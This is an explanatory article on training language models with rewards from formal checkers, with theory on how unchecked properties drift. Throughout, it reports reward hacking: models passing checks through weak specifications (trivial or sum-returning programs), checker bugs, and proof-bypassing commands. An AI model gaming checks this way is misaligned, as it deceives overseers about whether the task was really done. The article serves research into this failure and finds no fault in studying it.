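# Training AI models on rewards from formal checkers: what happens to the properties the checker does not test

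## What a formal checker rewards and what it leaves untested

A large language model first learns to predict text, then usually to imitate worked examples. Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a score called a reward, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. For several years the reward usually came from a second model trained to imitate human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that second model with a program that checks the output.

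A formal checker decides by fixed rules whether an output satisfies a specification, a precise, machine-readable statement of what the output must achieve. Mathematicians and software engineers built such checkers long before language models existed, to confirm proofs and to guarantee the behaviour of compilers and cryptographic software. Developers now also train models on the checkers' verdicts. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned this way from millions of problems. Together with a geometry system, AlphaProof reached a silver medallist's score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

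A specification rarely covers everything people want from an output. A program can meet its specification and still be slow, unreadable or insecure, and the specification itself can fail to capture the purpose of the task. Training on a checker's verdicts rewards the model for the properties the checker tests. It is an empirical question what happens to the other properties, and how often models learn to earn the reward by exploiting gaps in the specification.

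### Four kinds of formal checker

Researchers have drawn rewards from proof assistants, program verifiers, model checkers and plan validators.

- A proof assistant checks a mathematical proof step by step. Example: Lean accepts a proof that 0 + n = n for every natural number n only if each step follows from the rules.
- A program verifier checks that a program meets its specification on every permitted input. Example: Dafny confirms that a loop adding up the numbers from 1 to n always returns n(n + 1)/2.
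- A model checker takes a controller and a model of its surroundings, and checks every sequence of events the two can produce together. Example: a driving controller never enters the junction while the light is red.
- A plan validator steps through a plan and checks that each action is possible when its turn comes and that the goal holds at the end. Example: the robot's gripper is empty before it picks up the block, and the block finishes on the shelf.

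Formal checkers work in different ways. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) explains that in Lean a statement is a type and a proof is an expression, so checking a proof means checking that the expression has the right type. A small core program, the kernel, makes the final check. Dafny instead translates the program and its annotations into logical conditions and passes them to an automated solver. The person or model writing the program often has to supply hints, such as a loop invariant, which is a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop. Model checkers take requirements in temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always" and "eventually". *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models* (2022) describes the test as whether all trajectories of the controller and model combined belong to the set that the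 formula allows.

Unit tests, the usual way to check code, run a program on a few chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares unit tests with formal verification on a sorting function. Its unit tests cover three inputs, [1,2,3], the empty list and [3,2,2,1], so a program can pass all three and still fail on another. Its formal specification, for the Rust verifier Verus, covers every input, but the only condition the paper describes is that the output is sorted. A program that overwrote every element with zero would meet that condition, but it would fail the test on [1,2,3], which checks the whole output.

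A learned grader is a model that predicts whether an output is good. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) ranks such graders below executable checks because the grader "is itself a model and can therefore be gamed". People measure its reliability on samples, which does not guarantee that it will judge the next output correctly.

### From a verdict to an update

The most common method in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For one prompt the model samples a group of G outputs, the checker scores them, and the training program computes each output's advantage, which is how far its reward $r_i$ lies above or below the group's average:

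$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update then raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage, with a cap on how much one step can change them. Suppose the model samples eight programs and the checker accepts two, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted program has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If the checker accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

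Two accepted programs get the same advantage even if one is clear and fast and the other is neither. The update applies to the whole text of an output, including names and comments. Any trait more common in accepted outputs than in rejected ones therefore tends to spread, whether or not it contributed to acceptance.

Developers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the trained model's output probabilities move away from those of the reference model, the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. The full objective is then the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. With only these two terms, the penalty is what limits change in properties the reward does not depend on, and it limits wanted and unwanted change alike. Its strength varies a good deal between projects. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set β at 0.001 in *SpecRL*. Tan (2026)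 switched the penalty off in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT thesis on training models to write verified Dafny programs.

The reward often depends on more than whether the checker accepts the output. AlphaProof's reward is −1 for each proof step, which favours short proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) adds rewards for single steps to the reward for the whole proof. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses the plan validator VAL and gives +1.0 for a valid plan that reaches the goal, +0.1 for a syntactically valid plan that misses it, −0.1 when an action's preconditions fail and 0.0 for a syntax error. Output with a syntax error therefore scores higher than a well-formed plan with one impossible action. This ordering results from how the researchers converted VAL's reports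 into rewards, not from VAL itself.

A simpler method is to fine-tune only on accepted outputs. Wilf and colleagues let the model attempt each specification many times, keep at most one verified solution per problem, and train the original model to make those solutions more probable by minimising the average of −log p over their tokens. They then repeat this with the improved model. Verus never accepts a program that violates its specification, but it sometimes fails to find a proof for a correct one. They avoided GRPO because it would push the model away from those correct programs, whereas fine-tuning on accepted outputs leaves them out of training. Harmonic, a company that builds theorem provers, describes a related procedure for its own system in *Aristotle* (2025), with a filter that removes trivial proofs.

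The remaining method trains on preference pairs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) asked a model for several sets of driving instructions per task, converted each set into a controller, and counted how many specifications the model checker NuSMV confirmed. In each pair of responses, they preferred the one with the higher count. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other without a separate reward model. The share of specifications satisfied rose from 60% to above 90%. Because counting treats all specifications as equal, a controller that breaks one serious rule is preferred to one that breaks two minor rules. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses preference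 training, with feedback from a planner and a validator.

### What verification establishes

Huang and colleagues use a small Dafny method to show how little a successful proof can amount to. The method, `Max`, takes an array `a` of natural numbers and returns a number `m`. Its precondition, which the input must meet, is that the array is not empty. Its postcondition, which the result must meet, is this:

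`ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]`

This condition requires the result to be at least as large as every element. For [3,1,4,1,5], the right answer, 5, meets it, but so do 14 (the sum of the elements) and 100. The example's implementation is correct and Dafny verifies it, but someone relying on the specification could not conclude from the proof that the result is in the array.

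If a model instead receives this specification and has to write the program, it could write one that returns the sum of the array. This program satisfies the postcondition on every array, because a sum of natural numbers is never smaller than any of its terms. With a suitable loop invariant, it would verify and earn the full reward. Adding a clause that requires `m` to be an element of the array excludes this program.

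Huang and colleagues make the point exact by treating programs and specifications as sets. A behaviour is a pair (x, y) of an input and an output. Write ⟦P⟧ for the behaviours that the program P can produce. A specification S admits (x, y) when Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y) is true, and ⟦S⟧ is the set of all the behaviours it admits. Then:

- S is sound for P if ⟦P⟧ ⊆ ⟦S⟧: everything the program does, the specification allows.
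- S is complete for P if ⟦S⟧ ⊆ ⟦P⟧: everything the specification allows, the program does.

Verification establishes that ⟦P⟧ ⊆ ⟦S⟧, but not the converse. For `Max`, ⟦S⟧ contains ([3,1,4,1,5], 5), ([3,1,4,1,5], 14) and ([3,1,4,1,5], 100), while ⟦P⟧ contains only the first of these pairs. The specification also admits any output for an empty array, because Pre(x) is false and the implication is therefore true. The postcondition `ensures true` admits every behaviour, so Dafny will verify any program that terminates normally against it. The SpecRL reward therefore adds credit for specifications that exclude impossible pairs.

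"Sound" and "complete" also describe verifiers, with a different meaning. A sound verifier accepts only programs that satisfy their specifications, and a complete verifier accepts every such program. Verus is sound but not complete. A sound verifier can accept a correct program whose specification is very incomplete, as the `Max` example shows.

Neither inclusion involves what the task's author wanted. Let I be the set of intended behaviours. The aim is ⟦P⟧ ⊆ I, and the proof establishes ⟦P⟧ ⊆ ⟦S⟧, so we still need ⟦S⟧ ⊆ I. This requirement is weaker than completeness. For example, a good specification for a route finder may allow any of several equally short routes, although the program returns only one. But a formal checker cannot test whether ⟦S⟧ ⊆ I as long as I exists only in someone's head or in a paragraph of English. Tan states the same limit in logical notation: a verified program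 satisfies the given specification, which does not imply that it satisfies the intended one.

### How an accepted output can still disappoint

A checker flaw is a fault in the checker or the software around it that lets an output pass without satisfying the specification, that is, when ⟦P⟧ ⊆ ⟦S⟧ is false. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) points to a case in which the theorem-proving model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B exploited a vulnerability in Lean 4.9.0. Many flaws would be in the surrounding software. Dafny has commands that switch verification off or let the programmer assume a fact without proof, and Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. These are legitimate tools for unfinished work, so the grading software must reject outputs that use them. Tan's grader compares the preconditions and postconditions with the originals and searches for forbidden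 commands such as `assume false`. Without these checks, a grader would reward outputs that had not been shown to meet the original specification.

When a specification is weak, an output can satisfy it (⟦P⟧ ⊆ ⟦S⟧) without doing what the specification's author intended (⟦P⟧ ⊈ I), even though the checker works correctly. In one of Tan's tasks, a programming puzzle about packing cowbells, the postcondition required only that the result not be negative, and the model's program returned 0. A related form is vacuous satisfaction, where an output meets a conditional requirement by making sure the condition never arises. For example, a controller that must stop at every red light meets the requirement if it never drives up to a light.

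A specification can also become weak by going out of date. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studies decisions under rules written as executable code, where a program can decide every case exactly. An out-of-date copy that lacked one rule decided about 10% of 124,416 possible cases wrongly, and it would have made the same errors every time.

An unspecified property is one that people care about but the specification does not mention. The output can do the task while that property suffers. A version of `Max` that compares every element with every other one can satisfy the full specification and take a thousand times longer than necessary on a large array. Readability, security and the refusal of harmful requests are often unspecified too. Sometimes the omission is deliberate: *SLoSa* (2026), which trains small models to plan for robots, leaves plan length out of the reward for successful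 plans because its aim is acceptance by the validator. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* found that a verdict can reveal very little about an unspecified property. Its exact check on decisions chose between a faithful and an unfaithful explanation with an error rate of 0.504, about the same as chance.

The difference between a weak specification and an unspecified property depends on what counts as the task. If a customer needs an answer within a millisecond, speed is part of the task, and a specification that omits it is weak. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. With a better postcondition, the checker would have rejected the cowbell program, but nobody knows how to write a postcondition that requires code to be readable.

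### Exploitation and drift

Exploitation, which the wider literature calls reward hacking, means earning reward through a checker flaw or a weak specification instead of doing the intended task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a pattern in which, as training goes on, the model more often produces wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and average reward rises while performance on the intended task falls. GRPO can only reinforce what the model samples, so an exploit must appear by chance or already be present from earlier training before reward can make it common.

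Drift is a change in an unchecked property during training, whether or not the change helps to earn reward. Even if every proof is valid and every specification is perfect, the model's code may become harder to read, or its answers in ordinary conversation may change. Drift can also be an improvement. Harmonic's engineers at first forced their model to write informal comments between the steps of its Lean proofs. Lean ignores these comments. Later in training the engineers dropped the requirement, and the reward for finding proofs was enough by itself to make comments ubiquitous. The Harmonic team takes this as a sign that the comments help the search for proofs, and a human reader would probably welcome them too.

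Exploitation and drift call for different measurements. To find exploitation, researchers compare the pass rate, the share of outputs that the checker accepts, with the result of a withheld check, a second, stricter test that is never used in the reward. A growing gap between them suggests exploitation. To find drift, researchers have to choose a property in advance and measure it in both the trained model and the reference model. They cannot tell from a rising pass rate alone whether either has occurred.

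### The argument that formal rewards cannot be fooled

People who favour formal rewards say that other graders can be exploited. Training in effect searches for outputs that score well, so it will eventually find the mistakes of a learned grader, and it can find programs that pass unit tests but work only on the tested inputs. Wilf and colleagues add that such errors compound when the model's accepted outputs become its next training data. They argue that formal verification removes the learned grader and provides a sound reward signal, because any program the verifier accepts satisfies its specification for all inputs, so incorrect solutions never enter the training data.

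Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction*, an essay on the future of software verification, that it does not matter if a language model hallucinates nonsense, because the proof checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. Since the checker is a small piece of code that is itself verified, Kleppmann considers it "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past" it. Hubert and colleagues likewise rely on Lean's kernel for the soundness of AlphaProof's training.

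This strong argument rules out checker flaws but not weak specifications, because "incorrect" here means "in violation of the specification". The program that returns the sum for `Max` would enter the loop with a valid proof. The argument also doesn't apply to unspecified properties.

Even for checker flaws, the soundness guarantee covers only the kernel, while the reward comes from a longer chain of software that extracts code from the model's reply, inserts it into a template, calls the checker through a server and interprets the response. The proof assistant's small kernel is also the most favourable case. Dafny depends on a translator and a solver, both far larger. A model checker's verdict holds only for its model of the surroundings. Yang and colleagues, for example, note that their procedure implicitly assumes every action succeeds when the controller attempts it.

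Kleppmann concedes that as proofs become automatic, the challenge moves to knowing whether the properties proved are the ones people cared about. He regards this as progress, since writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. The comparison is fair, but specifications can still take a long time to write. Tan recalls that expert mathematicians spent a month translating a single theorem statement into Lean for one well-known project. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che et al., 2025) cites about 220 hours of work by two computer scientists to specify 50 entry-level programs.

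Reinforcement learning needs thousands or millions of specifications, so models write most of them. AlphaProof's training set came from autoformalization, the translation of statements from ordinary language into a formal one, which turned about 1 million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Hubert and colleagues used these statements whether or not they matched the originals, reasoning that a mistranslated problem is still a valid exercise in proving or disproving. That seems right for a system that only has to learn to prove things, but it does not carry over to a model learning to write programs people want, because a mistranslated specification rewards the wrong program. Where an informal proof was available, Harmonic used a judge to predict whether the formal proof was faithful to it, but no formal checker verified that prediction.

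## Theory: how far training on one property can move another

The objective described above, expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, has an exact solution, which we can use to calculate how much any other property of the outputs changes. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, did this for RLVR with safety as the unchecked property, and found little change in harmful answers among the models they tested. The same algebra works for readability, speed or anything else with a numerical score. It is much less clear whether real training meets the assumptions.

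### The optimum under a KL penalty

Cho and colleagues suppose that for each prompt the model first picks one of a finite number of token paths, roughly the approaches it could take, and then writes an output along that path. Path $a$ has a fixed chance $g(a)$ of leading to an output that passes the checker and a fixed chance $s(a)$ of leading to one with the unchecked property. Training changes only how often the model takes each path. Write $p(a)$ for the reference model's probability of taking path $a$ and $q(a)$ for the trained model's. For one prompt, training maximises

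$$F(q)=\sum_a q(a)\,g(a)-\beta\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

The solution multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(g/\beta)$ and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$q^*(a)=\frac{p(a)\,e^{g(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b p(b)\,e^{g(b)/\beta}$$

To see that nothing does better, rearrange this formula as $g(a)=\beta\log\frac{q^*(a)}{p(a)}+\beta\log Z$ and substitute it into $F$. The terms in $p$ cancel, which leaves

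$$F(q)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So $q^*$ is the only maximum.

The ratio between the probabilities of two paths $a$ and $b$ changes by a factor of $\exp\big((g(a)-g(b))/\beta\big)$. With β = 0.1, if $a$ passes ten percentage points more often than $b$, the ratio grows by a factor of about 2.7. With β = 0.001, the value in SpecRL, the same difference would give a factor of $e^{100}$. A path that the reference model never takes keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward.

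### The change in an unchecked property

Let $w(a)=e^{g(a)/\beta}$, and take every expectation and covariance below over the reference model's paths. Then $Z=E[w]$, and the average of $s$ at the optimum is

$$E_{q^*}[s]=\frac{\sum_a s(a)\,p(a)\,w(a)}{Z}=\frac{E[s\,w]}{E[w]}$$

By the definition of covariance, $E[sw]=E[s]\,E[w]+\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)$. Dividing by $E[w]$ and subtracting $E[s]$ gives

$$E_{q^*}[s]-E[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)}{E[w]}$$

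The unchecked property rises if it is more common on paths that often pass the checker, and falls if it is less common there. Cho and colleagues state this result as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their proof derives an equality, so under their assumptions the bound is the exact size of the change. A large covariance therefore guarantees a large change rather than only allowing one.

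If $g$ and $s$ are statistically independent across the reference model's paths, then so are $w$ and $s$, so their covariance is zero and the unchecked property does not change. Cho and colleagues expect well-designed verifiable rewards to achieve this, for instance by giving no reward outside the target task. But independence depends on what the reference model writes as well as on the checker. If the model's insecure programs are shorter and easier to verify than its secure ones, the covariance will be nonzero even with a flawless verifier.

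The condition also becomes very hard to meet when β is small. Zero correlation between $g$ and $s$ is not enough, because $w$ grows exponentially and gives most of the weight to the paths with the highest chance of passing. At β = 0.001, a difference of one percentage point in that chance changes the relative weight of two paths by a factor of about 22,000.

For prompts where independence fails, Cho and colleagues offer a worst-case bound. For any $s$ between 0 and 1,

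$$\big|E_{q^*}[s]-E[s]\big|\le\sqrt{\chi^2(q^*\|\,p)},\qquad \chi^2(q^*\|\,p)=E\left[\left(\frac{q^*}{p}-1\right)^2\right]$$

The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A score between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1, so the bound is informative only when χ² is below 1, meaning that training has changed the path probabilities fairly little.

### A constructed example: trivial and serious outputs

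In a made-up case, the checker has a weak specification. Ten per cent of the reference model's outputs are trivial, like the program that returns 0 for the cowbell puzzle, and they always pass. The other 90% are serious attempts, and one in five of them passes. So 18% of all outputs are serious and pass, 72% are serious and fail, and the pass rate is 28%.

If training can raise or lower the probability of each output individually, it multiplies the probability of every passing output, relative to the failing ones, by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$. As β goes to 0, the total probability of the failing outputs also goes to 0. Trivial outputs and serious passing outputs keep their original ratio of 10 to 18, so they end at about 36% (10/28) and 64%.

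Under the assumption of fixed chances, training can choose only between the two strategies, "be trivial" and "be serious", and cannot change how often each one succeeds. With β = 0.1, the weight of the trivial strategy is $0.1\times e^{10}\approx 2203$ and that of the serious strategy is $0.9\times e^{2}\approx 6.7$, so trivial outputs reach about 99.7% of all outputs.

| Share of outputs | Reference model | Training picks individual outputs (β → 0) | Training picks strategies (β = 0.1) |
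|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial, passing | 10% | 36% | 99.7% |
| Serious, passing | 18% | 64% | 0.06% |
| Serious, failing | 72% | 0% | 0.24% |
| Pass rate | 28% | 100% | 99.8% |

The final pass rates are almost the same, although good work more than tripled in one case and nearly disappeared in the other.

Good work disappears because four out of five serious attempts fail, and the ones that pass get no more reward than trivial outputs. If the model can't predict which serious attempts will pass, training can only make serious attempts as a whole more or less likely. With a pass rate of 28% and a large group, GRPO gives each passing output an advantage of about +1.60 and each failing one about −0.62. Trivial outputs always pass, so they average +1.60, while serious outputs average 0.2 × 1.60 − 0.8 × 0.62, or about −0.18. From the start, the typical update therefore makes serious attempts less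 likely.

Real training probably falls in between. On a prompt that the model sees many times, it can learn which answer passes. On a new prompt it needs a general rule, and "be trivial" is easier to learn than "be right". Training can also make the model better at serious work, which the example excludes by holding the chances of passing fixed. If training raised the pass rate of serious attempts to 90%, trivial outputs would rise to only about 23% of the total at β = 0.1, ignoring the KL penalty for the improvement itself. The outcome then depends largely on whether the model learns the task before the shortcut. The example helps explain a result in *Re:Form*, where the model writes the specification itself and a trivial specification is always available.

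When training can select individual outputs and the reward is pass or fail, the covariance formula implies that, as β goes to 0, the change in $s$ approaches the average of $s$ among the reference model's passing outputs minus its average among all its outputs. Researchers could estimate this difference before training by sampling the reference model and running the checker on the samples. In its first round, fine-tuning on accepted outputs, the method of Wilf and colleagues, has the same target distribution, which is that of the reference model's passing outputs. $s$ can change much more when training selects between strategies, as the table shows. The χ² bound is uninformative in that case because it allows a change of 3.0, while the actual change is 0.90 and the largest possible is 1.

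### Training without a KL penalty, or without reaching the optimum

Many projects train without a KL penalty, and none trains until it reaches the exact optimum. The covariance result survives both departures in a different form. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, follow an unchecked trait through a single update. Let ω be the probability of an output after the update divided by its probability before. The average of ω over the old model's outputs is 1, and the new average of the trait is $E[\omega s]$, so

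$$\Delta E[s]=E[\omega s]-E[s]=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

This is the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. It holds for any update, with or without a KL penalty, as long as an output's trait score doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it. If the trait is something inside the model, such as the activity of a feature, an output's score can change between versions, and the equation gains a second term. The formula of Cho and colleagues is the special case of one jump from the reference model to the optimum, with $\omega=w/E[w]$.

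Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt contained another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In separate runs, the suggestions were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. They then tested the models on 512 fixed questions where every suggestion was wrong. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. In the 10% and 25% runs, and in a control without suggestions, changing the suggestion had almost no effect by the end of training. The summed covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

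The reward in that experiment was never wrong. Following suggestions became more common because it correlated with being right during training, and the model continued to do it on questions where it led to errors. This resembles the choice between strategies, in which following the suggestion passes as often as suggestions are right and doing the arithmetic passes as often as a very small model can do it correctly.

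As Soubki and colleagues point out, the Price equation accounts for changes between two versions of a model but does not forecast them, because ω is known only after the update. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rough forecasting rule for GRPO. A behaviour that appears in a fraction π of outputs, with average advantage $\bar A$, gains log-weight $\kappa\eta\,\pi\bar A$ per batch, where κη is a constant of the training setup. The Beam developers fitted κη to a single run and used the rule to forecast reward gains and misbehaviour. They report that predictions were better when they used prevalence and advantage together than when they used the starting model's behaviour alone.

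The rule shows why the length of training matters. In the constructed example, trivial outputs start with a gain of κη × 0.16 per batch. If they made up one output in 10,000 instead of one in ten, the initial gain would be about 800 times smaller. A short run might then end before trivial outputs became noticeably more common, even with β = 0.01, where the optimum consists almost entirely of them. The KL optimum is therefore a poor guide to what a run with a very small β will produce. Cho and colleagues used a β of 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model and stopped training early, so the stability they measured may not come from the mechanism in their theorem.

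### Shared parameters and new prompts

The derivation also assumes that the probability of each path on each prompt can change separately. In a neural network, all these probabilities depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes one proof more likely can affect answers to unrelated questions.

This matters most for prompts outside the training set, because the reward and the KL penalty are both averages over training prompts. If a model trains only on Dafny problems, the objective contains no term for a request for help with a crime. So the theorem neither predicts nor limits a change in refusals, and the KL penalty protects refusals only insofar as keeping the model close to its original behavior on Dafny problems also keeps it close on other prompts. Cho and colleagues apply their theory to safety benchmarks after training on mathematics or code, which requires evidence beyond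 the theorem.

Theories of how training carries over are still simple. In *Training for Alignment*, Gao and Wolitzky (2026) model an agent that learns prescribed actions in some situations, responds by adopting preferences that compromise between its old aims and its new ones, and acts on those preferences everywhere else. In this model, the best training prescribes more extreme actions than the trainer wants in the trained situations, because only part of the correction carries over. If the agent's preferences can change in any way at all, the benefit of carry-over vanishes. The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training makes a model more likely to learn to reason about how to earn reward, rather than learn separate habits for each task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures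 make a trait more common. None of these works is specifically about formal checkers.

Guarantees for the reward itself are firmer. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove lower bounds on a trained model's average reward on new prompts from the same source as the training prompts. The bounds are tighter when the change in the model's parameters takes fewer bits to describe, so they compressed that change heavily. Their bounds came within 6–11% of the trained models' measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. In principle, the theorem covers any bounded score that a fixed function can compute, including a score for security. But Zhu and colleagues bound only accuracy on the task, and a model with a high guaranteed pass rate on new prompts could still produce output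 that is hard to read.

### Objectives that omit things people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) belongs to an older line of theory about what happens when an agent pursues an incomplete objective to the end. It describes the world by L attributes, all of which a person values. The agent's objective, the proxy, includes only J of them (J < L) and strictly increases with each one it includes. Each attribute has a minimum. The crucial assumption is a resource constraint. A function C that increases with every attribute must stay at or below zero, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.

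If the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

That may be acceptable, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask when the person ends up worse off. Their main theorem requires, roughly, that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on each attribute, together with some technical conditions, are one way to meet this requirement. Fully optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, as long as an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

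One of their illustrations is a content platform with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best allocation sets each attribute at 5, for a utility of 20. If no attribute can go below zero and the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, fully optimising the proxy sets those two at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, which lowers utility to 14.1. A platform that started near the best allocation would therefore reduce its utility by fully optimising the proxy.

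Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is for the agent to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. A KL penalty is a crude attempt at this, because it penalises all changes in the model's outputs, not just those that affect omitted attributes. The second is for the person to revise the proxy as optimisation proceeds, which for a formal checker would mean rewriting specifications during training.

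Formal checkers meet some of the theorem's conditions. Their specifications nearly always omit something that people value. Resources are also constrained by limits on output length and the solver's running time. A simple, slow algorithm is often easier to verify than a fast one, so a model could raise its chance of passing by giving up speed.

But a pass-or-fail verdict does not strictly increase with any attribute once the output passes. If a model's programs all verify, trading away an omitted attribute such as readability can't raise its reward. Graded rewards, such as AlphaProof's penalty for each proof step or a count of satisfied specifications, come closer to meeting the theorem's condition. Real training also stops long before complete optimisation. And some omitted properties don't compete with the reward. The informal comments in Harmonic's proofs, for example, became more common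 because they helped. So the theorem does not imply that training on a formal checker must ruin what the specification omits. The risk it describes is greatest on tasks that the model still often fails and where the omitted property makes passing harder.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, drop the resource constraint and compare two reward functions directly. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average total rewards it earns under the two functions. The pair is hackable if there are two available policies π and π′ with

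$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

So moving from π to π′ improves the proxy and worsens the true reward. Suppose a cleaning robot should clean three rooms of equal value. A proxy that rewards two of them equally is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy rewards only one room, such as the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but lower on the true reward.

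The weak specification for `Max` is also hackable. A model that always returns the sum has a higher pass rate than one that returns the true maximum 90% of the time and otherwise fails to verify, even though the sum is the wrong answer on most arrays.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if random policies are allowed, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The argument is simplest when a policy can toss a coin at the start to choose between following the best or the worst behaviour throughout. Changing the coin's bias gives mixtures of every value in between. Any other policy π therefore has the same value as some mixture under one reward, and the same value as some mixture under the other. If these mixtures differ, the one halfway between them is better than π under one reward and worse under the other, so the pair is hackable.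 The result still holds for policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy. For finite sets of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist, subject to a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem.

Language models sample their outputs at random, so in this sense almost every formal specification is hackable with respect to everything its author values. This is a weak conclusion, because the definition requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training would ever move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. A proxy can also count as hackable because some policy earns little proxy reward while doing a great deal of unrelated good, though such a policy hardly matters in practice.

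*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition. Reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under a base policy, but optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In the constructed example, if the reference model is the base policy and only serious passing outputs count as truly good, the correlation between passing and being good is about 0.75. Training that picks individual outputs raises the good share from 18% to 64%, so it is not reward hacking, although trivial outputs more than triple. Training that picks strategies is reward hacking, because it lowers the good share to 0.06% despite the fairly high initial correlation.

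### Theory of imperfect verifiers

More recent theory treats the verifier as a noisy measurement. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right outputs that it rejects. If errors strike at random within each class, the learning signal shrinks by the factor

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

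This J is unrelated to the J of the previous theories. When J is positive, the model still learns the right thing, but more slowly. When J is zero, the model learns nothing useful, and when J is negative, it learns the wrong thing. Experimental results are largely consistent with this, and some models tolerate a lot of noise. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 76% with clean rewards.

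This theory is misleading when applied to the constructed example. The verifier accepts 10 of every 82 outputs that are not good, so ρ⁺ is about 0.12, ρ⁻ is 0 and J is 0.88. The theory therefore predicts slightly slower learning, but good work nearly disappears if training selects among strategies. The verifier's errors in the example are not random. It accepts the same kind of output every time, so the model can learn to produce it.

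Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether the model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic tasks wrongly accepted outputs containing a particular trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. The loss of accuracy tracked the product of the trigger's initial frequency and its advantage, which also appears in the Beam rule.

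Formal checkers follow fixed rules, so a bad output that passes once will normally pass every time. The reassuring results about random noise apply better to some wrongful rejections, such as when a solver times out on a correct program.

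## Experiments in which the model writes the specification

Some researchers give the model a finished program and ask it to write the preconditions and postconditions. Programmers need these because Dafny checks each method using the specifications of the methods it calls, not their code. If a sorting method's specification guarantees only that the output is as long as the input, Dafny can't verify a caller that needs sorted output.

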